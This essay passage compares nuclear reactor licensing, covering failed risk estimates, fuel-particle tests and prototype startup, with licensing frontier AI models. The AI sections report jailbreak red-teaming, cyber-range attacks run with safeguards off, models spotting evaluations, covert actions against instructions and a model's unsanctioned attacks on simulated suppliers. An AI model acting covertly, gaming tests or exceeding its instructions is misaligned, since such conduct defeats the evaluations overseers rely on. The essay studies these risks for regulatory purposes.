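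Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would fail and release smoke once in 10 million flight hours, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the figure. NTSB chair Deborah Hersman said in AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire* that two such failures happened in the fleet's first 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 20,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which counted overheated cells, later reported three events in under 250,000 hours, at least 120 times the predicted rate.

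The main problems with Boeing's analysis were what it assumed and what it left out, rather than its arithmetic. AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) reports that the NTSB found Boeing had made wrong assumptions about what a short circuit in the battery would do, and that manufacturers had too little guidance on how to justify such assumptions. The Japanese investigators found that the fault tree they received left out the risk of heat spreading, and they criticised a test that hadn't reproduced how the battery was installed in the aircraft.

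The completeness problem arose here even in a component small enough to fit on a laboratory bench. Experienced designers made the estimate and a regulator checked their work, but it was still wrong by a factor of more than 100. This is only one case, and people remember it because the estimate failed. Many other aircraft estimates have presumably held up without attracting attention.

### The argument that nobody can validate these numbers

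Downer and Ramana criticize past errors, but they also argue that no one can know a reactor's reliability to the degree that regulators need, however honest and able the engineers are.

No reactor design runs long enough to prove a very low failure rate in service, so engineers must infer the rate from tests of components and models of how they interact. When the claimed rate is very low, even a small chance that the tests or models are wrong matters more than the rate itself. Reactors make the inference unusually hard because they are complicated, run for decades, and are affected by operators, corrosion, floods and earthquakes.

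Westinghouse calculated that its AP1000 reactor would have one core melt in about 2.4 million reactor-years. By the rule of three, it would take about 7 million reactor-years without a core melt to support that figure. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysts missed something and the true rate is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. That chance alone adds 1 in a million per reactor-year to the expected rate, more than twice what Westinghouse calculated. Defending the original figure would require being far more than 99 per cent sure that the analysis contains no such mistake.

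The AP1000 reactor has a novel emergency cooling system. If normal cooling fails, valves open and water from a tank in the roof runs down over the steel containment vessel, while air drawn in through openings in the surrounding concrete building carries the heat away. This needs no outside electricity, the loss of which was a large part of the Fukushima disaster, but the tank holds only enough water for about three days. Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear executive turned critic, argued that the openings would make a radioactive leak both more likely and more serious. Downer and Ramana note that when the designers gave up conventional pumped cooling, they also gave up decades of experience with it. A new design can therefore have a lower calculated failure rate than its predecessors even though there is less reason to trust the calculation.

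Downer and Ramana add that a reactor whose reliability engineers can't predict is probably unreliable, because engineers need the same knowledge to predict failures as to prevent them. They give good reasons to doubt the reliability estimate, but this further argument is weaker, because a plant can be safe even if its estimate is doubtful. An engineer who isn't sure how strong a beam must be can make it three times thicker, and the building may be very safe although nobody can say how safe. Much of defence in depth works this way.

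Defenders of risk assessment also reply that reactors are not a special case. Whenever a bridge or aircraft failed, engineers had judged it safe beforehand, and they improved their methods afterwards. These defenders see a meltdown as a reason to correct the analysis and keep using it.

*Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) contrasts flying, where everyone accepts that an aircraft will occasionally crash, with nuclear power, where nobody expects any plant to melt down. Downer has also argued that airliners became so reliable mainly through experience in service, and much less through the calculations submitted for certification. Large fleets fly for millions of hours, investigators study each accident, and manufacturers change their designs slowly, so lessons from one model still apply to the next.

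Boeing departed from established practice by using a new kind of battery in the 787. The prior estimate of the battery's failure rate proved badly wrong, and airline service exposed the error in little more than a year. An error of the same size might take centuries to show up in a reactor fleet. Feedback comes even faster in frontier AI than in aviation, but developers change their models too quickly for anyone to learn much about each model's rarer failures.

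### How AI forecasts have fared

No AI risk model has yet been put to a test like the 787's, because the catastrophes in question haven't happened. Forecasts of the steps that lead towards them can be checked, and several have been wrong.

In the 2025 biology study, most participants expected that language models would match the team of virologists only after 2030. Testing showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts thought the annual risk would be five times higher once models reached that level, so anyone who quoted their 0.3 per cent estimate as the current risk would have been using the wrong figure.

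In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models made people better at laboratory work. It found no significant benefit on its main measure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, generalist forecasters had predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also said that the risk would double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. Experts had underestimated how well the models would do on a written test, but high scores on that test turned out to be a poor guide to what novices could do in a laboratory. The trial tested models from 2025, so a licensing authority in late 2026 would need a new trial.

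Forecasts about AI speeding up its own development have also been wrong, and faster progress leaves less time to check each new model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a much higher estimate for Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the assessment team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

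METR's estimate is an expert judgement with a wide range. METR said that neither 1.3 nor 3 times the old pace would have surprised it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is far above METR's figures, which is a good reason not to use such polls to measure the company's progress.

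Anthropic had published a lower figure in its August 2026 risk report, which said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, METR also read a private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. The August figure compares research with and without AI, while METR's own estimate compares present progress with past progress, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

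Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it found the evidence that those models were below the threshold unconvincing, and considered it plausible that they had already crossed it.

In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this claim. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and the summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. A regulator deciding before release wouldn't have had that evidence.

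People notice the forecasts that fail, so these cases don't establish how often AI forecasts are wrong. The biology study is better evidence than most because the institute recorded the predictions before anyone ran the test. A licensing authority could routinely ask every expert whose estimate an applicant relies on to predict the results of a few forthcoming tests, and give more weight to those who do well. Risk analysts have used this kind of performance weighting since the 1990s. Skill at predicting test scores may not extend to epidemics, but poor predictions would be a reason for caution about the expert's other estimates.

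### What the estimates are still good for

Estimates that get the frequency of accidents wrong can still rank a plant's weaknesses correctly. If an analyst underestimates the frequency of every accident sequence by a factor of ten, the ranking doesn't change. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that designers and regulators had focused on. Four years later, a stuck valve and confused operators caused the accident at Three Mile Island. NUREG-1150 identified the loss of all alternating-current power as a leading danger at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant similar in design to the damaged Fukushima reactors. The Fukushima reactors lost their cooling this way, although a tsunami caused the power loss.

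A ranking of risks fails when some estimates are further off than others. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that US nuclear plant assessments assumed ageing does no damage, pressure vessels can't fail, and workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. An analyst who assumes a vessel can't fail will rank its failure last, however weak the vessel is. Similarly, a developer that assumed thieves couldn't copy its model's weights would rank theft last, however weak its security was.

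For AI, expert estimates may be most useful for finding out which unknown matters most. In a model of cyberattacks, for example, the estimated damage might double if attackers could write malicious code faster, but rise tenfold if they could choose their targets better. The developer should test target selection first, even if every figure in the model is a guess. Experts may agree on which unknown matters most even if they disagree about the total damage.

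A regulator can also ask whether a system would be acceptable if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 100, as the 787's was. Boeing's remedy met that test better than its original design had. Boeing changed the battery to make overheating less likely, and put it in a steel enclosure with a vent to the outside so that the aircraft could survive a battery failure. In January 2014 a cell overheated in a 787 at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the enclosure contained the damage.

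## Tests before operation

An applicant can replace some expert estimates with measurements, and section 50.43(e) requires enough measurements to check the applicant's computer models. But a test result applies directly only to the setup that was tested. Boeing's battery test hadn't reproduced how the battery was installed, so its result was weak evidence of how the battery would behave in the aircraft. Anyone who relies on a test has to justify applying its result to the real system.

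### From parts to whole systems

Nuclear engineers test new reactor designs in stages. The NRC staff's 2017 roadmap defines a separate-effects test as an experiment on one process, such as how quickly heat passes from a steel wall to rising air. An integral-effects test uses a large model of the plant to find out how its many parts affect one another when they work together. Engineers test a full prototype plant last, and only if the smaller tests leave questions unanswered.

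The roadmap starts with simple tests. Applicants first ask whether they need to test single components, then the controls and operators, then whole systems, the nuclear reaction itself, and the interactions between systems. They also ask whether a scaled-down test would be enough. If the results don't support the safety claim, the applicant has to change the test's objective or redesign the plant.

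Engineers also use the results to check the computer codes that predict accidents. Separate-effects tests show how large the error in each equation may be. Integral-effects tests show whether the equations work together, but a code can match an integral test by luck. If it overestimates both the heat entering the coolant and the heat leaving it, the predicted temperature may still match the measurement. The two errors may not cancel in the real plant, so engineers want both kinds of test.

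### Testing coated-particle fuel

The best recent example is TRISO (tristructural isotropic) fuel, the coated-particle fuel planned for Long Mott. Each particle is about a millimetre across, and the safety argument depends on how often the coatings break.

The US Department of Energy began a test programme in 2002. Its engineers pressed thousands of particles at a time into small graphite cylinders, sealed the cylinders in capsules, and put the capsules in a test reactor in Idaho. Gas flowed through each capsule to radiation detectors. When all of a particle's coatings broke, radioactive krypton and xenon escaped into the gas and the detectors registered a spike.

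In the first campaign, about 300,000 particles spent roughly three years in the reactor and none failed. By the rule of three, the failure rate was below about 1 in 100,000. Gas flow problems made the count from the second campaign less certain, but at most four of about 114,000 particles failed. Engineers then held some of the used fuel in furnaces for about 300 hours at accident temperatures. The table combines the two campaigns.

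| Test | Particles | Particles with all coatings broken | Failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the test reactor | 412,336 | 4 or fewer | Below 1 in 45,000 |
| Furnace at 1,600°C | 52,156 | 1 | Below 1 in 11,000 |
| Furnace at 1,700°C | 12,400 | 0 | Below 1 in 4,000 |
| Furnace at 1,800°C | 32,380 | 3 or fewer | Below 1 in 4,200 |

One gas-cooled reactor design allows 2 failures per 10,000 fuel particles in service, and the upper bound on the failure rate from the test reactor is one-ninth of that. No particles failed at 1,700 degrees, but the upper bound there is slightly higher than at 1,800 because engineers tested fewer particles.

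The engineers also counted partial failures, in which the silicon carbide layer broke. This layer holds in radioactive metals such as caesium. It broke in 3 particles at 1,600 degrees and in 28 at 1,800 degrees, even though they tested fewer particles at the higher temperature. Heat was clearly weakening the fuel, but they could not have seen this from total failures alone, which were too rare.

In a real accident, the fuel heats up over many hours and then cools, so a test at constant temperature is a simplification. An earlier German test had reproduced this heating and cooling, and about 20 particles failed, a larger share than in similar fuel held at a constant temperature. The Americans therefore ran two such tests, peaking at 1,695 degrees, and saw no failures.

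A reactor of the Long Mott type would hold roughly 4 billion particles. At a failure rate of 1 in 45,000, nearly 90,000 of them would break. Designers can accept that because each particle contains so little radioactive material.

### When the test rig damaged the fuel

The programme's last campaign, from 2018 to 2020, was meant to qualify fuel made on a pilot production line. It used about 570,000 particles in five capsules. In *AGR-5/6/7 Final Release-to-Birth Ratio Data Analysis*, Pham and Scates (2022) estimate that a few hundred particles failed in Capsule 1, about 15 in Capsule 3 and four in Capsule 2. They identified no failures in the other two. A computer simulation had predicted no failures in Capsules 1 and 3, but engineers had expected some in Capsule 3 because it ran hotter than a reactor normally would.

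Capsule 1 held more than half the fuel. If 300 of its 309,000 particles failed, the rate was about 1 in 1,000, five times the design limit. In the three other capsules meant to run at normal temperatures, four of about 206,500 particles failed, which puts the rate below about 1 in 23,000. Whether the fuel met the design limit therefore depends on whether Capsule 1 is included.

The programme's director argues that the rig was at fault. Demkowicz (2022), in *AGR-5/6/7 Capsule 1 Investigation*, reports stripes of foreign material on the graphite block that held the fuel. The stripes lined up with the thermocouples (the wires that measure temperature) and, like them, contained nickel. Cai (2023) considers it likely that the nickel attacked the silicon carbide.

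Engineers had seen a little of this in the second campaign and had restricted nickel in places hotter than 1,050 degrees. Their calculations put the thermocouples in Capsule 1 below that temperature. But a design error had made the spacers around the graphite block too small, so the block could slip sideways. A shift of a thousandth of an inch would heat the thermocouples by about 50 degrees.

This explanation is convincing because it rests on physical traces and the engineers already knew that nickel could damage the coatings. Still, the programme found its reason for setting aside its worst result only after seeing that result, and a regulator should examine any such reason closely. Furnace tests on fuel from Capsule 2 provide evidence in the fuel's favour. *Destructive PIE and Safety Testing of Six AGR-5/6/7 Capsule 2 Compacts* (2025) reports no failures in three cylinders at 1,600 degrees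 and one complete failure in a fourth at 1,800.

### What the NRC accepted

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, collected the results of the first two campaigns in *Uranium Oxycarbide (UCO) Tristructural Isotropic (TRISO) Coated Particle Fuel Performance* (2019). It asked the NRC to let any developer cite these results if its particles were similar enough. The NRC agreed, but its *Final Safety Evaluation* covers only the particle, not the graphite ball or cylinder around it. The coatings must fall within the range of thicknesses and densities that the programme tested, and the developer must show that its uranium kernels are a suitable size.

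A developer whose reactor would operate outside the tested range needs more data. Kairos Power, which is designing a reactor cooled by molten salt, uses the same type of particle under conditions that the US programme didn't cover. It plans its own irradiation tests in Europe and has a computer code, checked against the US data, to help with them.

This is a useful example for AI licensing. The regulator approved a set of test results and a description of what they apply to, so that later applicants know when they have to test again. AI developers publish many test results, but they rarely say how much a model can change before the results no longer apply.

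### When a small rig misleads

The fuel tests used real particles at full size. Engineers can't test a whole cooling system at full size, so they build a smaller one. The change in size can alter the physics, an effect called scaling distortion.

Suppose a test rig is one tenth of the plant's length, width and height. It has a hundredth of the plant's surface area and a thousandth of its volume, so each litre of coolant has ten times as much surface to lose heat through. The rig could stay cool in a test while the real plant overheated. Engineers can add insulation, or keep the full height and make the rig narrower, because height drives natural circulation. But narrow pipes have more friction. No small rig matches the plant in every respect, so engineers decide which effects matter most and try to keep those in proportion. They may also repeat a test at several sizes to see whether the result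 changes.

A small rig can also make a plant look worse than it is. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on Semiscale, a small, electrically heated model of a water-cooled reactor. Steam rushing towards the broken pipe carried most of the emergency water out before it reached the core. German engineers later repeated the experiment in a full-sized vessel. The steam flowed mainly towards the side with the break and water ran down the other side, so more water reached the bottom than expected from the small rigs.

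### The same stages for AI

AI evaluators have arrived at a similar sequence. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and the simplest ones resemble separate-effects tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 narrow hacking tasks at least once. On a second set of problems, which require planning and recovery from mistakes, its average success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A third set uses real software and hardware, and neither model solved any problem in its hardest class.

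In attack testing, often called red-teaming, testers check a model's safeguards by trying to make it do what its developer has forbidden. Anthropic had 183 people attack a prototype system of filters for more than 3,000 hours. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguard on every forbidden question. In February 2025 the company opened a revised version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two versions differed, so this isn't a strict comparison, but 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would have been a poor basis for calling the system secure.

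A controlled trial measures how much a model helps a person. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of up to about ten people two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, and those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

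In the laboratory, by contrast, access to language models did not clearly help novices. Active Site's trial in mid-2025 randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks they attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Four people in the group with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against five in the other group (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, their best estimate was that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

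These results show why a regulator would want trials of the whole task as well as its parts. A person who gets better answers on a screen may still contaminate a sample or give up. The laboratory trial is the most realistic of the three, but it took a summer, and requiring such a trial for every new model would delay each one by months.

### Simulated networks and the December 2026 result

Hacking is easier to test from start to finish, because evaluators can build the target. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs models against simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete and contains weaknesses that the institute planted for models to find. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

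Zero Energy, a newer cyber range, has no planted entry point. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The results came out on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
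|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Without human help, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before.

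Three conditions made the attack easier. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. Nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the error can't fully explain the attack's success.

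Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would defeat this network at least 78 per cent of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because the institute tested only one, and repeating the run would not change that. The test also does not show how the models would do against a security team. A typical run lasted 15 hours, which would give alert defenders some time to notice, but nobody measured whether they would.

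Switching the safeguards off was the right choice for a licensing decision, much as analyses of design-basis accidents leave out ordinary equipment. A regulator needs to know what a model could do if someone got past its refusals or stole its weights. The test showed this for one hardened network. Finding out whether a user of the public version could get that far requires attack tests on the safeguards.

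The timing would also concern a regulator. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its report about two weeks after OpenAI had launched the model. The institute's chief executive said it had expected the range to remain a challenge for much longer. Once a model succeeds every time, the range can't measure how much more the model can do, or whether the next one is more dangerous. The fuel engineers could look for the point of failure by turning up the furnace, but the institute has to build a harder network.

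### What a failed attempt proves

A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. It may also have failed by chance. A model that succeeds in 22 per cent of attempts would still fail twelve times in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

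For example, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in the spring a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the later version also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A regulator who had treated the earlier failures as proof of safety would have been wrong within weeks or months, even though the architecture had not changed.

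Some developers therefore take precautions when tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, even if the tests haven't shown it. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Early tests of Astra didn't establish that it had reached this level, but OpenAI said it could not rule the level out, and strengthened its controls. The institute later said its own results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models. This precautionary rule is sensible for novel systems, but a developer could always meet it by declaring that its tests were good enough. The regulator would have to decide how much testing is needed before a negative result counts, for instance by specifying the testers' skill, tools, time and computing budget.

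### Predicting large models from small ones

AI developers train small models first and extrapolate from their results to predict how larger ones will perform, which works well for some measurements. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says that it accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted success on a set of programming problems, but found other abilities hard to predict. On one task, for example, results had been getting worse as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

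On long tasks, a steady improvement in a model can produce a sudden jump in its success rate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets only one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 98 per cent per step, it completes the attack about half the time. A tester who counted only complete attacks would see almost no success from the first model and might be surprised by the second. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning, as counting broken silicon carbide layers did for the fuel. The AI Security Institute does this for The Last Ones, where Claude Opus 4.6 never reached the end but completed 16 steps on average.

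Forecasts based on past progress can be wrong even when the records are good. The institute also measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length of task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then beat the earlier projections. Over a year, doubling every eight months would make the tasks about three times as long, while doubling every 4.7 months would make them about six times as long. So a regulator could use small models and past trends to decide which tests to prepare, but should still test the finished system.

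### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a fuel particle, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) examined whether models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

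A model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. In tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

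This problem affects some results much more than others. Knowing that a network is simulated doesn't give a model the ability to break into it, so the Zero Energy result stands. Reassuring results are weaker evidence, because a model that recognised the test might behave better than usual or do less than it can. Bad behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model may be more inclined to exceed its instructions, or it may have realised that nobody would be hurt. A cautious regulator would assume that it would act the same way outside a simulation until someone showed otherwise.

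### Tests built from real use

One approach is to make tests look more like ordinary work. In late 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported taking past conversations, removing identifying details, and having a new model write the next response. Models were much less likely to identify these conversations as tests than they were with the usual artificial ones. Such tests also help with the problem of getting representative inputs, which Littlewood and Strigini raised, because the requests come from real users.

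Tests that replay old conversations with a new model also have gaps. The user in the old conversation was replying to an older model, so once the new model responds, nobody knows what the user would have said next. If the model is an agent, testers have to imitate the websites and files from the original conversation, and mistakes in the imitation can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Attempts to cause a catastrophe are too rare for a random sample of conversations to contain many, so testers would still have to write those cases themselves.

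The larger difficulty is that past conversations record what people asked of older systems. They are probably a good guide to what people will ask of a slightly improved chatbot. But if a new system can run a company department or keeps learning from each customer, its users will give it jobs that nobody gave older systems, and testers will have no past conversations about those jobs to replay.

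## Prototypes and staged release

When a new system will do jobs that no older system did, tests of its parts and records of past use leave questions that can be answered only by running the whole system. Nuclear regulators address this by allowing the owner to test safety features on a prototype plant, a reactor of the intended design. The nearest equivalent in AI is staged release, in which a developer makes a model available to more users or for more uses in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last.

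### How the prototype option works

Section 50.43(e)(2) lets an applicant for a nuclear plant license replace the usual evidence with acceptable tests of a prototype. The tests must cover a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accident sequences. *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* (eCFR, 2026) defines a prototype as similar to the standard plant "in all features and size", though it may have additional safety features during testing. The owner can also use it as a commercial power plant.

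On the ordinary route, an applicant has to finish all its tests before the NRC can issue a licence. A prototype applicant can run some of them later, on the plant itself. Its application describes each of these later tests, the equipment that depends on it, and the result that would count as success. The NRC still has to find the plant safe enough to run with untested features, so it may impose extra requirements until those tests are done.

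In their 2017 roadmap, NRC staff mention remote sites, additional safety systems, stronger emergency plans, start-up in small steps, limits on operating conditions, and licences that expire early. They want each measure to address a particular gap in knowledge. The applicant estimates how wrong its safety analysis could be, predicts how much the tests will reduce that error, and chooses restrictions that keep the plant within its limits until the tests are done. It should also propose in advance the conditions for lifting each restriction.

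Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's fuel must stay below 1,600 degrees in an accident. The computer model predicts 1,400 degrees at full power but could be wrong by 250, so the NRC can't approve full power. At half power the model predicts 1,000 degrees, and even a 250-degree error would leave a wide margin. The owner runs at half power, measures the temperatures in controlled tests, and finds that the model's error is at most 100 degrees. If the owner can show that this also holds at full power, the worst case there is 1,500 degrees and the NRC can lift the half-power limit.

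A prototype doesn't replace the smaller tests. A test reactor can hold fuel for months at temperatures higher than a power plant would normally reach, so it is better than a prototype for finding the safety margin. In 1986 the Commission said that it favoured prototypes, but its 2007 rule left them optional. When the staff wrote the roadmap, the US industry had considered the prototype route for many years but never used it.

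### Starting a reactor in steps

Engineers start up every new reactor in steps, whether or not it is a prototype. They first test the pumps, valves and controls without fuel. They then load the fuel and withdraw the control rods until the reactor becomes critical, meaning that the chain reaction just sustains itself, as it does in every working reactor. The first critical run produces almost no heat. After further tests at low power, the operators raise the power in stages and compare their measurements with the predictions.

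Early reactor tests are safer because most of the dangerous material doesn't exist yet. Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which cause much of the lasting contamination after an accident, build up as the reactor runs. After a month of operation, fuel contains roughly a sixtieth as much of them as it does after five years. Operators can also keep decay heat low by running the reactor for only a day before a test.

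Equipment in the first plant of a design tends to fail more often early in the plant's life, and the safest tests provide the least information. A zero-power run checks the physics of the chain reaction but not whether the cooling works. Some characteristics of the core also change with age. The core of a water-cooled reactor may take four or five refuelling cycles to settle, and the Department of Energy once proposed a demonstration period of at least five years for a gas-cooled prototype.

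### EBR-II and Fermi 1

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that ran from 1964 to 1994. On 3 April 1986, engineers brought it to full power, disabled the automatic shutdown, and switched off the main pumps. The sodium leaving the core quickly became much hotter. This heat made the core expand, so more neutrons escaped instead of splitting uranium, and the power fell almost to nothing. Natural circulation then carried away the decay heat. In a second test that day, the engineers went back to full power and cut off the system that normally removed heat from the reactor's sodium. The reactor shut itself down again, and neither test damaged the fuel.

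This evidence from EBR-II is about as strong as a designer could hope for, because it came from a real reactor at full power with its main protection switched off. But EBR-II produced only about 20 megawatts of electricity. A smaller share of the neutrons escapes from a larger core, so expansion may slow the chain reaction less. The developer of a bigger sodium-cooled reactor still has to show that its own core would behave the same way.

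The engineers had also built up to these tests with milder ones, and their plant had two decades of operating experience. Just over three weeks after these tests, the operators at Chernobyl ran a safety test with several protective systems disabled, after letting the power fall far below the planned level. In their reactor, boiling water sped up the chain reaction, and the test ended in the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. Testing accident conditions on a real plant can cause an accident, so the NRC has good reason to add protections during the testing period.

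Fermi 1, a larger sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, had its accident while its operators were still raising the power. On 5 October 1966, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and some of the fuel in two assemblies melted. The reactor was running at roughly 15 per cent of its licensed power, and no dangerous amount of radioactive material escaped. The owners took well over a year to find and remove the plate. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed permanently two years later.

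The designers had added the zirconium plates late in the project to make a meltdown less dangerous. This illustrates why section 50.43(e) requires evidence about how safety features affect one another. It also complicates the case for adding safety features to a prototype, since each addition could also fail.

Fermi 1 stood about 30 miles from Detroit. In 1956 the government's safety advisers warned that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, allowed construction anyway. Labour unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit, ruling that the Commission could wait to make its full safety finding until the owner asked to operate the reactor. Starting the reactor in steps limited the damage from the 1966 accident. Its closeness to Detroit would have mattered much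 more if the accident had happened at full power, after years of operation.

### The argument over requiring prototypes

The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks developers of new reactors should have to demonstrate them before selling them. In *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021), Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, argued that vendors' safety claims relied too much on analysis and too little on experience with full-scale plants. He wanted the Department of Energy to suspend its programme for two commercial demonstration plants until the NRC decided whether their designs needed prototype tests first. One was the gas-cooled design planned for Long Mott. Lyman acknowledged that these demonstrations could delay commercial use by at least 20 years and cost billions of dollars.

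Developers reply that such a requirement would kill many projects. The owner of a plant that costs $5 billion would pay $350 million a year in interest at 7 per cent, even if the regulator allowed only half power. Atomic Insights' *Can prototype nuclear reactors be licensed in the US under current rules?*, an article by a supporter of nuclear power, suggests using a research licence instead. But under that licence, sales of electricity and other products may cover no more than half of the plant's annual costs. The article concludes that owners of small plants could afford this but owners of very large ones could not. It points to the US Navy, which built full-scale prototypes on land before putting new kinds of reactor in ships. The first stood inside a mock submarine hull, surrounded by water.

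A reader who commented on the article was more worried about the extra requirements. If a company hopes to save money by building without a concrete containment, but the NRC demands one for the prototype, the company might struggle to get the requirement dropped from later plants. This is a fair objection to conditions with no clear end, and it explains why the NRC's staff want applicants to propose in advance how each condition would end.

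The two sides disagree less about small reactors. A prototype that costs a tenth as much delays much less revenue, and it has less radioactive material to release in an accident. Lyman's case is strongest for large plants, whose owners can least afford to wait.

### Hermes and the reactors that started in 2026

Kairos Power is building a reduced-scale reactor, Hermes, in Tennessee before its planned commercial plant. Hermes is cooled by molten salt and will produce 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity. Because it is much smaller than the commercial plant, it doesn't meet the definition of a prototype plant, and Kairos will have to show how its results apply at full size.

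The NRC granted Kairos a construction permit for its Hermes 1 reactor in December 2023, the first in more than 50 years for a reactor not cooled by water. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulator extends Hermes 1 reactor construction deadline*, the agency has since extended the completion deadline by 28 months, to April 2029. Kairos blamed delays in developing a first-of-a-kind design and expects to finish in 2028. It has already broken ground on Hermes 2, which will supply up to 50 megawatts of electricity to the grid. Kairos may therefore build a good part of Hermes 2 before it has much experience operating Hermes 1.

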